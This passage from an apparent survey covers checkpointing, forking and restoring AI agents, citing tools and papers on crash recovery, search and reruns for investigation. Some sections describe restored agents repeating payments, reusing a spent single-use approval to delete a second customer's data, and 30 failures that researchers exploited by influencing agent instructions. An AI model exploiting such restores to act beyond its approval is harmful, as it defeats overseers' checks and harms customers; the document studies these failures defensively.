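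Once the money has gone, the shop can only try to reverse the effect with a compensating action. In Gray's example, a travel agent books a flight, a car and a hotel with separate companies, and each booking leaves a log entry with instructions for cancelling it. These can include asking a person for help if nothing else works. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem generalized this approach as the saga, a series of transactions *T*₁ to *Tₙ* with a compensating transaction *C* for each one that may need reversing. If the saga fails after *T*₃, the system runs *C*₃, *C*₂ and *C*₁. Each transaction commits as soon as it finishes, so a saga can last for days without locking anyone out of the data. However, other people can see and act on the results before the saga cancels them.

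Compensation therefore has to allow for what others have done since. If a saga reserves one of ten kettles and another customer then reserves one, eight remain. Cancelling the saga's reservation should leave nine, but restoring the old value of ten would also erase the other customer's reservation. Percentage changes are harder to undo. Stonebraker and colleagues mention a 10% pay rise followed by a separate rise of $5. Weekly pay of $1,000 would go to $1,100 and then $1,105. Undoing the 10% rise should leave $1,005, but dividing $1,105 by 1.1 gives $1,004.55.

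They consider a result correct if it matches the state one would get by restoring everything to the start of the failed process and then running only the other people's transactions. Compensation alone, they say, doesn't guarantee this. They also advise putting any irreversible step last, which is hard for an agent that chooses its steps as it goes.

Even a perfect compensation would not reset the environment for an experiment. If the customer pays back the $30, the ledger now contains a refund and a repayment that were not there before, and a copy of the agent that reads the ledger may well draw conclusions from them.

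### Capturing whole machines

For the parts of an agent's state on the shop's own computers, engineers can avoid most of this by copying the entire machine. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a computer's hardware that can run an operating system. The host computer can pause it and save its memory, processor registers, device state and disk, which is often a large file on the host. When a host loads this saved image, the virtual machine resumes at the next instruction. The programs inside don't have to cooperate, and the image includes their working memory, which a crash-consistent backup of the disk leaves out.

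Such images are large, but duplicating them with copy-on-write takes little extra space. Elnozahy and colleagues describe the technique for saving a running program. The system marks all the program's memory as read-only and lets the program continue. When the program tries to write to a page, a small block of memory, the hardware interrupts it, and the system copies that page before allowing the write. Copies of a virtual machine can likewise share each page or disk block until one of them changes it. Twenty full copies of a machine with 8 gigabytes of memory would take up 160 gigabytes. If the copies share the original and each changes 1% of its memory, they take up 9.6 gigabytes in total.

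A tool can also save a few programs without saving the operating system beneath them. This is difficult because the operating system holds part of a program's state, such as its list of open files and the messages waiting for it. CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore In Userspace), a Linux tool begun in 2011, gets this information through interfaces that Linux provides, some of which CRIU's developers added for the purpose. It freezes a group of processes, lists their memory regions, open files and connections, and briefly inserts code into each process to copy out its memory. To restore them, it creates processes with the same identification numbers, reopens the files at the same positions, puts the memory back and resumes each process at the saved instruction.

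CRIU saves the location of an ordinary open file and the program's reading position in it, but not the contents. If someone has edited the file since, the restored program continues with the edited version, so the files need a snapshot from the same moment. CRIU can also rebuild the program's end of a network connection, but this helps only if the other end is still open. A virtual-machine image has the same limitation, since a database on another machine may have closed the connection after the image was saved. Developers later built agent sandboxes on these tools, so the sandboxes also can't restore anything outside the machine.

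### Replaying a break-in

ReVirt, which researchers at the University of Michigan presented in 2002, is probably the closest precursor to rerunning an agent to find out why it acted. They built it to help administrators investigate computer break-ins. Ordinary logs were poor evidence because they omitted so much that investigators often had to guess, and because an intruder who controlled the operating system could delete or forge them. ReVirt ran the operating system inside a virtual machine and kept the log outside it, where the intruder could not normally tamper with it.

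ReVirt applied log-based recovery to an entire machine, starting from a copy of the disk made while the machine was switched off. It logged all input from outside, such as key presses and network messages, and the exact point at which each interrupt occurred. An interrupt is an outside event that makes the processor break off its current work. To identify that point, ReVirt recorded both the position in the program and the number of branches executed since the previous interrupt, because a loop passes through the same instruction many times. With the disk copy and the log, it could repeat the whole run instruction by instruction, including everything the machine had sent out.

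One of the researchers used the system as a desktop computer for a day and produced only 0.2 gigabytes of log. Logging slowed the test programs by at most 8%, though running in a virtual machine slowed programs that used the operating system heavily by up to 58%. In one accuracy test, ReVirt replayed a run with 15 million calls to the operating system and 55,000 interrupts without deviation.

The researchers also broke into their own machine through a flaw that could be exploited only with the right timing. They planted an altered version of the command that lists files and added a back door. The replay reproduced the break-in, and they could pause the replay at each stage to examine the machine.

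An investigator could also leave the replay at any point, let the machine run live and type new commands into it. These commands changed which instructions the machine executed, so the investigator could no longer use the log to continue the replay from there. To see the rest of the original run, the investigator had to return to a checkpoint saved before interfering or start the replay again.

The same would happen with the refund agent. A ReVirt log of the shop's machine would contain the model's replies as incoming network messages, so a replay would reach the decision to pay without calling the model. But if the owner removes the note, the harness sends the model a different context that has no reply in the log, so the copy has to call the live model from that point on.

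## From saved conversations to saved machines, 2023 to 2026

A developer can easily rerun a chatbot from an earlier point by cutting the saved conversation off there, editing a message if necessary, and sending the text to the live model again. The first agents were almost as simple to rerun. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent answering questions from text could undo a step by cutting the end off its prompt, with almost no overhead.

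Treating the saved conversation as the saved agent was reasonable, because anything a language model keeps between calls can be rebuilt from its context. The company hosting the model may store intermediate calculations to speed up the next call, but it can redo them from the same text.

This is still a good approximation for a single decision. If the shop has the exact context, tool definitions and settings from just before the refund, it can compare the model's next step with and without the note. It doesn't need a copy of the order database, because the model chooses that step from the context alone.

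A saved conversation stops being a good approximation of an agent's state once the agent's tools change something outside it. Suppose a coding agent deletes a configuration file, upgrades a library and starts a test server. If the developer cuts those three steps from the conversation, the file stays deleted, the library stays upgraded and the server keeps running, but the agent has no record of any of it. A crash causes the opposite problem when the agent restarts on a fresh machine, because its conversation still shows it installing a library that the new machine doesn't have.

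### Three recovery boundaries

Most current systems restore the framework's state, the workspace files or the whole sandbox. A framework is a library of ready-made parts for building harnesses. LangGraph, a well-known one, saves the conversation and other data that the harness holds. *Snapshots*, from the documentation of another framework, Strands Agents, describes a snapshot as structured text containing the fields the developer selects. Such snapshots are small, and a person can read and edit them, but restoring one doesn't undo what a command did to the machine.

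Some coding assistants also save the files in the folder where the agent is working. Anthropic's Claude Code does this so that users can return to earlier versions. In *Fork, Explore, Commit*, Wang and Zheng (2026) point out that it copies individual files and misses changes made by shell commands, which are typed into a terminal to do things such as install a package. In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that shell commands made up 60.4% of the tool calls in their recordings of agents working on Terminal-Bench. The text of a command seldom shows what it will change. A command to run a Python script looks the same whether the script edits files, starts a server or only prints a number.

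A snapshot of the whole sandbox includes the files, the running programs and their memory, so nobody has to guess what a command changed. E2B, which provides sandboxes for agents, does this by saving an entire virtual machine. The machine has to pause while it is saved, for about four seconds per gigabyte of memory according to E2B. The snapshot doesn't include anything outside the machine, so the refund agent's orders, notes and payments would be outside all three boundaries.

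### Editing and branching a run by hand

Some early tools let a person start several versions of an agent from the same point. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, built one called Vivaria. According to METR's *Glossary*, users can start new copies of an agent, called agent branches, with different settings or prompts to explore how it would behave in a given situation. The branches all run in one container and share its files, so when one branch edits a file, it changes for the others too. METR therefore used branches only for elicitation research, which looks for the prompts and settings that bring out an agent's best performance. For rigorous evaluations, it gave each agent its own container.

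METR has since begun moving to Inspect, a testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), according to METR's *Vivaria*. Inspect can save long evaluations at intervals in case of a crash. UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing* lists what Inspect saves: the agent's state, chosen folders in the sandbox, and the history of events. Inspect doesn't save the memory of running programs, tools still at work, or effects outside the sandbox.

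Microsoft's AGDebugger comes closer to a tool for finding causes. Epperson, Fourney and colleagues built it for teams of agents that work by messaging each other (*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, 2025). One team had a planner, a programmer, and separate agents for running code, reading files and browsing the web. AGDebugger saves every agent's state before each message. A user can go back to an old message, edit it or leave it unchanged, and continue from there in a new session. The old session remains available for comparison.

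The developer of each agent writes the functions that save and restore its state, and decides what to include. For the web-browsing agent, a checkpoint holds the page's address and the scroll position, but not the state of scripts running on the page or of the website itself. Epperson and colleagues call this a "good enough" policy, because it puts the agents close to where they were and they can look around again before continuing. That works for fixing a bug. In an experiment, though, the page may have changed since the original run, and nothing would alert the user.

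Eight people with experience of language models each spent 30 minutes using the tool to try to steer a failed run to the right answer. All eight edited at least one message, but only two succeeded. On average, they rated the reset function 4.9 out of 5. The tool lets users retry from a checkpoint without editing anything, which is in effect a placebo continuation, but it doesn't require them to. Someone who edits a message and then gets the right answer can't tell from one run whether the edit made the difference. Epperson and colleagues list this as an open problem.

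### What a crash test found

Wu, Chang and colleagues measured how much the choice of boundary matters. They took 50 Terminal-Bench tasks that an agent had solved, repeated each one with a crash at a random point, and restored different parts of the state. In one version of the experiment, called trace replay, the agent received the model's recorded replies from the successful run, so it issued the same commands whatever happened. In the other, a live model continued after the crash. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

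| Restored after the crash | Trace replay | Live model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the agent started again | 100% | 100% |
| Conversation and files | 48% | 34% |
| Conversation only | 6% | 28% |

When only the conversation was restored, nearly all the earlier work was missing. The recorded commands relied on that work and usually failed. A live model did better, probably because it receives the error messages and can redo some of the missing work.

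After the files were restored, the live model did worse than a replay of the recorded commands. Wu and colleagues explain that an agent may notice something missing and try to fix it in ways that push the run further off course. Suppose the crash stopped a test server, so the next command produces an error. The replay continues with the remaining commands, which may not need the server, but a live agent might decide that the configuration is wrong and rewrite a file that was fine.

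The difference is only seven tasks out of 50, so some of it may be chance. But the live model solved all 50 when it restarted from the beginning, so bad luck on a second attempt can't explain most of the failures after an incomplete restore.

Recorded replies can hide a gap in the snapshot because they don't react to it. A live copy does react, but an investigator may wrongly attribute its odd behaviour to the change they were testing.

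In a larger test, the researchers replayed 100 recorded tasks for each of three agents, again with one crash per task. Restoring the conversation and files was enough for 28% of Terminal-Bench tasks with Claude Code and 42% with iFlow, another coding agent. On SWE-bench, a set of bugs from real software projects, it was enough for all 100. SWE-bench checks only the final code fix, and later steps in its tasks rarely need a program left running by earlier ones. Terminal-Bench checks the machine itself, including any server the agent was supposed to start.

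There is disagreement about how much of an agent's state to save. Wang and Zheng suggest that saving files is enough for most current uses, since today's agents mostly store their progress in files. That seems right for fixing bugs, but the Terminal-Bench results suggest that work with servers and long-running programs requires saving more than files.

### How Crab avoids most snapshots

Saving everything after every turn (one model reply and the tool calls it leads to) is the obvious solution, but it is slow when many sandboxes share a server. With 16 sandboxes on one large server, Claude Code's typical task took 107 seconds, the same as without crashes or snapshots. With 96 sandboxes, it took 476 seconds instead of 126 because they all shared the same disks. Restarting from the beginning after each crash took only 201 seconds. Most of the delay comes from saving the memory of running programs.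 Saving 64 programs at once, each with a gigabyte of memory, took 47 seconds, while a snapshot of the files alone took at most 22 milliseconds.

Wu and colleagues built Crab to get the same recovery with less overhead. It runs outside the sandbox and requires no change to the agent. All messages between the agent and the model's provider pass through it. The agent sends a request to the model only after its tools have finished, so Crab treats each request as the end of a turn and forwards it.

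Crab then identifies what the turn changed. Programs create, delete, rename and write to files through system calls, which are requests to the operating system. Crab records these calls with eBPF, a Linux feature for running small monitoring programs inside the operating system. It also checks whether processes have started or ended, and uses Linux's record of modified memory pages to check whether the surviving processes have written to their memory.

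Crab is meant to count only lasting changes. Nearly every shell command starts a process that ends moments later, so counting these would make almost every turn seem to need a snapshot. Crab skipped the snapshot on 87% of turns with Claude Code, 70% with iFlow and 75% with SWE-agent, the agent used on SWE-bench. In 2,063 turns that the researchers labelled by hand, Crab missed no changes and wrongly reported a file change in 2.3% of the turns without one.

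When something has changed, Crab saves the files, the processes or both. It uses ZFS, a file system with fast snapshots, for the files and CRIU for the processes. It takes the snapshot while the model is working on its reply, and if the reply arrives first, Crab withholds it until the snapshot is complete. For at least half the tasks, the agent never had to wait. Even with a crash in every task and 96 sandboxes on the server, the typical task took at most 1.9% longer than one without crashes or snapshots, and Crab recovered all the tasks correctly. These tests replayed recordings, so they don't show how a live model would have continued.

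Some agents run inside the sandbox. Their memory changes at every turn, so Crab leaves them out of its checks, and after a crash an agent may be a turn behind its files. In one example, an agent writes "a" to a file and then adds "b". If the restored agent repeated the second step, the file would contain "abb". Crab prevents this with a form of log-based recovery. It answers the agent's repeated requests from its log, without running the commands again, until the agent has caught up.

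Each recovery point falls after the tools have returned their results and before the agent receives the model's next reply, which happens to be where the shop would want to start its copies. The shop could also start copies from the skipped turns, because Crab logs the conversation at every turn and can combine that log with the latest snapshot of the machine.

### Making each snapshot cheaper

The snapshots that Crab does take can still be slow. Most snapshots of running programs take 0.7 to 1 second. Older tools were often slower. When Xu and colleagues timed six of them in 2025, CRIU took 1.4 seconds to save and restore a program with 2 gigabytes of changed memory, and it did not save the program's files. Docker, a common container system, took 6.9 seconds for 2 gigabytes of changed files and did not save memory. An Amazon virtual machine took almost six minutes even when nothing had changed.

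A program that searches for a solution may go back dozens of times per task, so these delays add up. Dong and colleagues recorded agents fixing bugs and found that an average step changed 12.2% of the memory and about 0.005% of the files, so they designed DeltaBox to save only the changes.

DeltaBox stores files in layers. A program that opens a file gets the version in the highest layer that contains the file, and all new writes go into the top layer. To take a snapshot, DeltaBox freezes the top layer and puts an empty one above it. To restore, it switches back to the list of layers from the time of the snapshot and adds an empty one for new writes. Linux already had a layered file system, but nobody could change its layers while programs had files open. Dong and colleagues removed this restriction. Switching back takes about 0.2 milliseconds, however far back the snapshot is.

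DeltaBox saves and restores running programs with fork, a long-standing Unix operation. A process that calls fork gets a near-identical child, which shares its memory by copy-on-write. At each snapshot, the agent's process forks and DeltaBox freezes the child. To go back, DeltaBox ends the current process and forks the frozen one, and the new child continues from the instruction where the snapshot was taken. Frozen processes take up memory and may have to be discarded, so DeltaBox also makes a copy with CRIU in the background that it can restore from instead.

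A program can run several sequences of instructions, called threads, at once, but fork copies only the thread that calls it. If an agent used other threads for its connection to the model, that connection would be broken when the agent was restored. DeltaBox therefore keeps the connection in a separate process. If the agent still has several threads or child processes when DeltaBox takes the snapshot, DeltaBox uses CRIU instead.

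The files and the memory also have to match. DeltaBox captures both while the agent's process is idle between actions, and waits until a restored process's files are in place before sending it commands. A snapshot can be restored only after both parts are registered, so nobody can restore half a snapshot left by a crash.

DeltaBox takes an average of 10.83 milliseconds to save, all of it while the model is working, and 1.86 milliseconds to restore, or 9.29 with the CRIU copy. On the same work, E2B's software took 1,072 milliseconds to save and 425 to restore. Saving and restoring took up 41.5% of a search's total time with E2B's software, compared with 1 to 2% with DeltaBox.

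Some of this speed comes from saving less of the machine. E2B saves the whole virtual machine, while DeltaBox runs many branches inside one machine, where they share the operating system's core and every file outside the folder that DeltaBox manages. If one copy changes a shared file, the others are affected, much as in Vivaria. This may be harmless when an agent is fixing code in a single folder, but in an experiment one copy's actions could change another copy's result. Dong and colleagues also say that DeltaBox does not undo changes on remote services. After a restore, the agent can safely repeat a download, but not a write to somebody else's database.

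### Branch contexts

Wang and Zheng want operating systems to offer forking as a basic service. They propose the branch context, a group of processes with its own view of the files. A program creates several branches from one starting state, which stays fixed while the branches exist. Each branch tries a different solution. The first to succeed commits its changes to the starting state, and the others become invalid. A branch can also have branches of its own, so an agent might try three strategies with two variants of each.

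Wang and Zheng built BranchFS, the part that handles files, which runs without administrator rights. When a branch first changes a file, BranchFS copies the whole file into that branch's folder. If a branch deletes a file, BranchFS leaves a marker so that the original doesn't reappear. Creating a branch takes about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the starting folder has 100 files or 10,000. Committing a megabyte of changes takes 2.1 milliseconds. The part that would control processes and memory, a new Linux system call named branch(), was only a design when they published the paper. Network requests and other outside effects remain when a branch fails, and they suggest that a future version could withhold these until the commit.

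The first-commit-wins rule suits a search, because an agent fixing a bug needs only one working fix, but an experiment needs every result. If the shop ran 60 copies and kept only the first to grant the refund, it would learn that a refund was possible, which it already knew. BranchFS could still supply the separate folders, but the investigator would have to save each branch's outcome before the first commit invalidated the other branches.

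### Letting agents go back

Nearly all these systems were built mainly for recovery, search and training. The exception is AGDebugger, which was built for inspection. Wu and colleagues mention crashes, cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at short notice, and reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns from the successful ones. When attempts shared their first steps, forking them reduced the text the model had to process by 40 to 64% in one of their tests.

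Waypoint, from the Columbia University group DAPLab, is a tool for search. It works with StateFork, a common set of commands for starting, saving and restoring an agent's environment. StateFork also works with other tools, including Docker, CRIU and one type of lightweight virtual machine, so a developer can run the same agent with different snapshot tools and compare the results.

While building Waypoint, the group underestimated how much depends on the terminal. An agent types commands in a session that has a current folder, stored variables and background jobs, and later commands rely on all of these. The shell, the program that interprets the commands, is attached to a terminal device, so both have to be saved. Waypoint saves the files, the processes and the terminal session together.

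DAPLab used StateFork to run the same search on Terminal-Bench with different tools. Running the agent 20 times from the beginning solved under 30% of the tasks after more than two hours. Docker, which restores only files, did about as well. The container system Podman, combined with CRIU, also restores memory, but it did worse than Docker. The group blames slow snapshots and agents getting confused about their missing terminal sessions. Waypoint matched the 20 separate runs in under ten minutes and then overtook them. As in the crash test, restoring more of the state didn't always help when something the agent relied on was still missing.

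*SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made the state easier to save by restricting the agent. Its harness waits for every command to finish and forbids background processes, so between turns everything that matters is on the disk or in the context. SPROUT saves both, and to go back it starts a fresh virtual machine from the saved disk. It never saves mid-turn, because the model has already committed to all of that turn's tool calls and there would be no matching context to continue from. An investigator could apply the same restrictions to agents that don't need background programs, but an agent that used them in the original run would be rerun under different conditions.

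After a failed attempt, SPROUT has the same model read the test results, choose a point to return to and write the first step of a new attempt. On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, this raised the share that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna solved from 42.5% to 85.8%. Four separate attempts reached 68.1% and used more than twice as much text. Restoring the same kinds of snapshot without the suggested first step reached 49.6%, so going back was only a small part of the gain. The test results also gave SPROUT information that an agent working alone wouldn't have.

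In training, the same method raised the score of a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, from 62.7% to 84.3% on a set of difficult software bugs. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 74.5%, and each training step took 3.77 hours instead of 2.28.

### AgentRewind and the paired checkpoint

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent decide when to go back. The system records a checkpoint, *dₜ* = (*cₜ*, *sₜ*), each time the model is about to make a decision, where *cₜ* is the agent's context at step *t* and *sₜ* is the state of its files. An agent that is stuck gets a list of earlier checkpoints, chooses one and writes a note about what went wrong. AgentRewind then restores the context and files from that checkpoint and adds the note to the context.

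In one task the agent had to repair a software library and make a catalogue of image files, six of them deliberately damaged. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. When the agent couldn't go back, it later made new damaged files, but their contents differed from the originals and it failed the task. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before it ran the catalogue program, kept its finished repairs, used the right setting and passed every check.

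The researchers tested this on 82 long engineering tasks of their own, adapted from existing collections. GPT-5.4 solved 62.2% of them by carrying on as usual and 87.8% with AgentRewind. They then removed one part at a time:

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Files restored, context left as it was | 65.9% |
| Context and files restored, no note | 51.2% |
| Context restored, files left as they were | 43.9% |

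The last version did worse than never going back, presumably because the agent's context no longer described its files. The second row is closest to the design of Guo and colleagues, who keep the context when they restore the environment. In this test, a short note worked better than the full record of the failed attempt, though the comparison covers only one model and one set of tasks.

An experimenter would have to turn the note off, because it tells the copy about later events that the original didn't know about at that point. AgentRewind also restores only the workspace folder. Zhuang and colleagues say it can't undo network requests, calls to outside services or changes in programs running elsewhere. It takes earlier tool results from its log instead of repeating the calls, so going back wouldn't itself order the kettle refund again, but the new attempt might.

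One of their tests resembles an experiment on forks. They took 50 failed runs and made two copies of each, with the same context and files. Both copies received the same message, which said that the agent had repeatedly failed and should try something different, but only one could go back. The copies that could go back solved 30% of the tasks, and the others solved 8%. Because both copies started from the same state, the ability to go back is a plausible cause of the difference. The test shows that the tool helps, but not why the 50 runs had failed.

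The researchers also ran their main tests three times from the beginning, with the temperature at zero. All three runs ended the same way in 74.7% of the 656 combinations of task, model and method. In the rest, the agent solved the task in some runs and failed it in others, although nobody had changed anything between runs.

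## How restored agents came to hold states that never existed, March to August 2026

A restored agent rarely repeats itself exactly. A different second attempt is harmless if the agent is editing files, and may be the reason for restoring it, but it can cost money if the agent is making a payment. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, March 2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers $500 to a man named Bob and labels the transfer with a random reference number. A later tool call crashes the agent, and the framework restores it to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent makes the transfer again with a new reference number. The bank recognises duplicates by their reference numbers, so it pays Bob another $500.

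A reference number works like an idempotency key, so it prevents a duplicate payment only if the retry repeats the same number. After a restore, the model writes the request again with a new random number. Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code running on Qwen3-32B, an open model, and a simulated bank. The bank paid twice in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. Ten trials is a small sample, but the result isn't surprising, since two random reference numbers almost never match.

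Restoring an agent can also bring back permissions it has already used. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data by giving the agent a single-use code. The agent deletes the data, and someone restores the agent to the moment just after the approval. It has the code again and no record of using it. If the server checks only that the code is genuine, the agent can delete a second customer's data under the first approval. This worked in both trials, while a server that kept a list of used codes rejected the reused code every time. Zheng and colleagues also cite a bug report about HashiCorp Vault, a program for storing passwords and keys, in which a single-use code reappeared after someone restored a snapshot.

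They found complaints about repeated or leftover side effects, including e-mails sent twice and customers charged twice, for all 12 agent frameworks and tools they looked at. These complaints are bug reports, so they don't show how often this happens.

### Replaying an action or declaring a fork

ACRFence is a proposed program that sits between the agent and its tools. It logs every irreversible action, along with the tool used, the details of the request and the branch of the run it belonged to. After a restore, a second language model compares each new request with the log. The model ignores details that vary from run to run, such as reference numbers and times, and focuses on those that show what the agent is trying to do, such as the amount and the recipient.

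If the new request means the same as the old one, ACRFence returns the stored result and no money moves. Otherwise, ACRFence blocks the request, shows the old entry, and requires the run to declare itself a fork with a new branch name. ACRFence also warns the agent before it tries to reuse a spent permission.

The researchers hadn't built ACRFence when they published, so nobody knows how often the model doing the comparison would be wrong. Some cases look hard to judge, such as a restored agent that asks to send Bob $500. It may be repeating the first transfer or paying a second invoice, and the two requests could be identical.

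An August follow-up with the same lead author, *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026), replaces the comparing model with an exact check. In its example, a school approves the purchase of one laptop and the agent authorises payment to one supplier. The agent then goes back to a checkpoint from before the approval to consider another supplier. It may now ask for approval again or pay both suppliers.

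In the proposed system, a trusted program keeps a record that the agent can't alter. Before it allows a restore or a fork, it lists every way the task could still finish within the school's rules, given what has already happened. It removes any that could make a required result impossible. If none remain, it refuses and produces a proof that no safe way exists. The record must identify which calls concern the same purchase, because the text of a call doesn't show whether it is a repeat or a new order. The researchers verified the core of the method with the proof checker Lean. Someone has to specify the possible steps and rules beforehand, so the method suits a purchasing procedure better than an agent that plans as it goes.

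### Frameworks that disagree about resuming

Developers can't rely on the frameworks to handle this, because the frameworks differ on what should happen to finished work when an agent resumes. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) compares the documentation of three frameworks. According to the documentation, CrewAI does not rerun finished work. LlamaIndex Workflows may rerun steps before a pause, so developers are expected to make those steps safe to repeat. LangGraph stores the results of finished tasks so that it can reuse them.

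Khan then tested five frameworks with simple scripted programs instead of models, and no two behaved alike. LangGraph reused finished results after a pause but ran the work again after a crash. CrewAI ran a finished step again, although CrewAI promises not to do this. A counter in CrewAI's state still ended at the right value because CrewAI had rebuilt that state from its starting values. Only a log outside the framework showed that the step had run twice. If the step had charged a card, the customer would have paid twice and the agent's state would have looked normal.

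### What a restore puts together

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu and colleagues, August 2026) gives the most general account of these failures. Wu's group is not the one that built Crab. Their model divides an agent system into components, such as the conversation, the workspace files, a running program or a second agent. Each component goes through its own sequence of local states. A checkpoint records the local states of a set of components, *K*, and this set is the checkpoint's recovery boundary. The outside world, *W*, is everything outside the agent system, such as a mailbox or a bank's ledger, and a restore does not change it.

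Suppose the system saves a checkpoint at time *t*₁ and restores it at a later time *t*₂. The resumed agent then consists of three parts:

- the components in *K*, in the states they had at *t*₁;
- the other components, in whatever states they happen to have;
- the outside world, *W*, as it is at *t*₂.

A component outside *K* may be newer than the checkpoint if it kept running, or older if it crashed and restarted from scratch. Even if the checkpoint covers every component, restoring it returns only the agent to its state at *t*₁, while the world outside the agent remains as it is at *t*₂.

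Wu and colleagues require "execution continuity", meaning that everything an agent carries across a restore must be consistent with an uninterrupted run. A restore can violate this by producing a combination of states that no uninterrupted run could reach. It can also produce a reachable state but then allow a step that no uninterrupted run would allow, such as a second payment under one approval. Both can happen even when the checkpoint is intact and the restoring software works correctly.

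### Five failures

Missing internal state means the checkpoint leaves out a component the agent needs later. For example, an agent checks a configuration file for a new service and notes that it is valid. The checkpoint includes the note but not the temporary folder containing the file. After a crash, the note is restored but the folder is reset to its original template, so the agent deploys a file that nobody has checked.

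The checkpoint may also contain every component but have recorded them at different moments, which makes its state inconsistent. For example, an agent might repair a security flaw, test the repair and note that the tests passed. A restore then brings back the conversation from after the tests but the files from before the repair. The restored state isn't a consistent cut, because it includes the note but not the repair that the note depends on. The agent may then hand in the flawed file without testing it again.

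Some tools can leave an agent in a state that never existed because they restore some parts of it without the others. Cline, a coding assistant, lets users restore the files, the conversation or both. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, restores the chosen version of the files but removes only the latest turn of the conversation. *Rewind sessions for agents*, part of the documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), warns developers not to rewind a session while it is active, because the kit doesn't update all the parts together. Rewinding also doesn't change state that belongs to the user or the whole application rather than to the session, so a note in shared memory would survive.

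A sound checkpoint can be out of date by the time it is restored because external state has changed. For example, an agent has a list of current employees who may receive confidential documents, and one of them leaves the company after the checkpoint. The restored agent still has the old list and sends that person the next document.

An agent may also get a different result when it reruns a step. Suppose it tests a program with a random selection of tests before releasing it. The selection includes the only test that reveals a defect, but the run crashes before recording the result. After the restore, the agent draws another selection, misses the defect and releases the program. LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, tells developers to expect different results because model calls and requests to other services after the checkpoint run again.

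Finally, a restore can make an agent forget an effect it had on the outside world. This can lead to repeated payments, but it can also leave an effect that nobody is tracking. For example, an agent asks a cloud service for a new access key and crashes before recording it. After the restore, it asks again and gets a second key, which it manages properly. The first key still works, but the agent doesn't know it exists.

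### How often the failures occurred

Wu and colleagues took 241 tasks from Terminal-Bench and 106 from AgentBench, which covers command lines, databases and a simulated household. They ran all 347 tasks on five systems with DeepSeek-v4 as the model, for a total of 1,735 executions. In each execution, they restored one randomly chosen checkpoint and looked for the five failures. The table gives the share of executions in which each failure occurred. The shares for single systems are calculated from their counts.

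| System | Missing internal state | Inconsistent internal state | Changed external state | Different outcome on rerun | Forgotten external effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86.5% | 0% | 28.5% | 65.7% | 4.9% |
| CrewAI | 94.5% | 0% | 0% | 79.5% | 2.0% |
| Hermes | 73.2% | 69.2% | 12.7% | 63.4% | 3.2% |
| Cline | 81.8% | 71.8% | 0% | 79.3% | 1.2% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 15.9% | 50.4% | 0.3% |
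| All five | 67.2% | 28.2% | 11.4% | 67.7% | 2.3% |

E2B had neither internal failure because it pauses the whole sandbox and saves its files and memory from the same instant, so nothing inside is missing or saved at a different time from the rest. But if the harness runs on another machine, as the refund agent's could, the context is outside the snapshot and both failures become possible again.

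The other zeros are less impressive. LangGraph and CrewAI save only the framework's own state, all at one point in the run, so the saved state has little else to contradict. The files they leave out count as missing rather than contradictory. CrewAI showed no changed external state because its checkpoints dated from the start of the task, before the agent had learned anything about the outside world that could go out of date.

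The systems also saved at different times. Four followed their own rules, but E2B has no automatic rule, so Wu and colleagues took a snapshot after every tool call. They therefore advise against reading the table as a ranking.

The 2.3% rate for forgotten external effects depends almost entirely on the choice of tasks. In most of them, the agent works with local files, databases or simulated rooms and never makes a payment or sends an e-mail, so it has no external effects to forget. An agent that mostly issued refunds would presumably have a much higher rate.

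It is also somewhat unclear what the percentages count. Agents, again using DeepSeek-v4, read the record of each run, worked out which later steps depended on which earlier states, and marked the states that mattered for security. They were told to mark a state if changing it could make the task fail or alter its outcome, a broad definition that includes many ordinary bugs. The figure for different outcomes is based on three reruns per case, and more reruns would probably have revealed more differences.

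The researchers checked all the results by hand and agreed with the agents 99.5% of the time. The agents reported missing internal state a little too often and overlooked about one in ten of the forgotten effects. But the paper doesn't report how many people did the checking or how often they agreed with one another. The check shows only that the agents applied the definitions correctly, not whether a missing file would have led to harm in a real company. The researchers did pick 30 of the failures and try to exploit them, assuming that an attacker could influence the agent's instructions, and all 30 attempts succeeded.

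### When "now" changes its meaning

Restoring a checkpoint can bring back every word of the context but change what some of the words refer to. Wu and colleagues counted 1,357 expressions in the saved states whose meaning depended on circumstances outside those states. The most common were "now" (222 times), "current state" (178), "this environment" (87) and "currently" (83). If an agent recorded a decision based on the current time but didn't record the time itself, it will apply that decision to a different time after a restore.

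Suppose a customer asks to return a toaster on day 29 of the shop's 30-day period, and the agent writes that the order is "currently within the return period". Three days later, the shop restores two copies of the agent with identical contexts. One might rely on the note and grant the refund, while the other looks up the date, finds that the period is over, and refuses.

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) found that 18 models often ignored how much time had passed between messages and relied too much or too little on old context. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) isolates the effect of elapsed time by changing only the date that the harness supplies with a stored conversation. An investigator could test whether the delay since the snapshot affects the agent's decision in the same way, by running some unchanged copies with the original date and others with today's.

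Wu and colleagues recommend writing down exact times, versions and names from the start, which helps with future checkpoints. For an old checkpoint, an investigator can set the sandbox's clock back, but remote services will still send today's date. The investigator can also replace "now" in the context with a date, but that changes what the agent reads.

### Recording before or after acting

Wu and colleagues tested whether an agent could avoid forgotten effects by saving its state at the right moment. They used 96 short workflows: 30 payments, 31 messages and 35 changes to resources such as files or accounts. Each workflow had two versions. In one, the agent acted and then recorded that it had acted, and in the other it made the record first. The researchers caused a failure between the two steps and restored the latest checkpoint.

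When agents acted before recording the action, 90 of the 96 workflows failed, usually because the restored agent had no record of the action and repeated it. A shop's agent may refund a customer twice this way. When agents recorded the action first, 93 workflows failed because the restored agent found a record of something it had never done and skipped it, so the customer may never get her refund.

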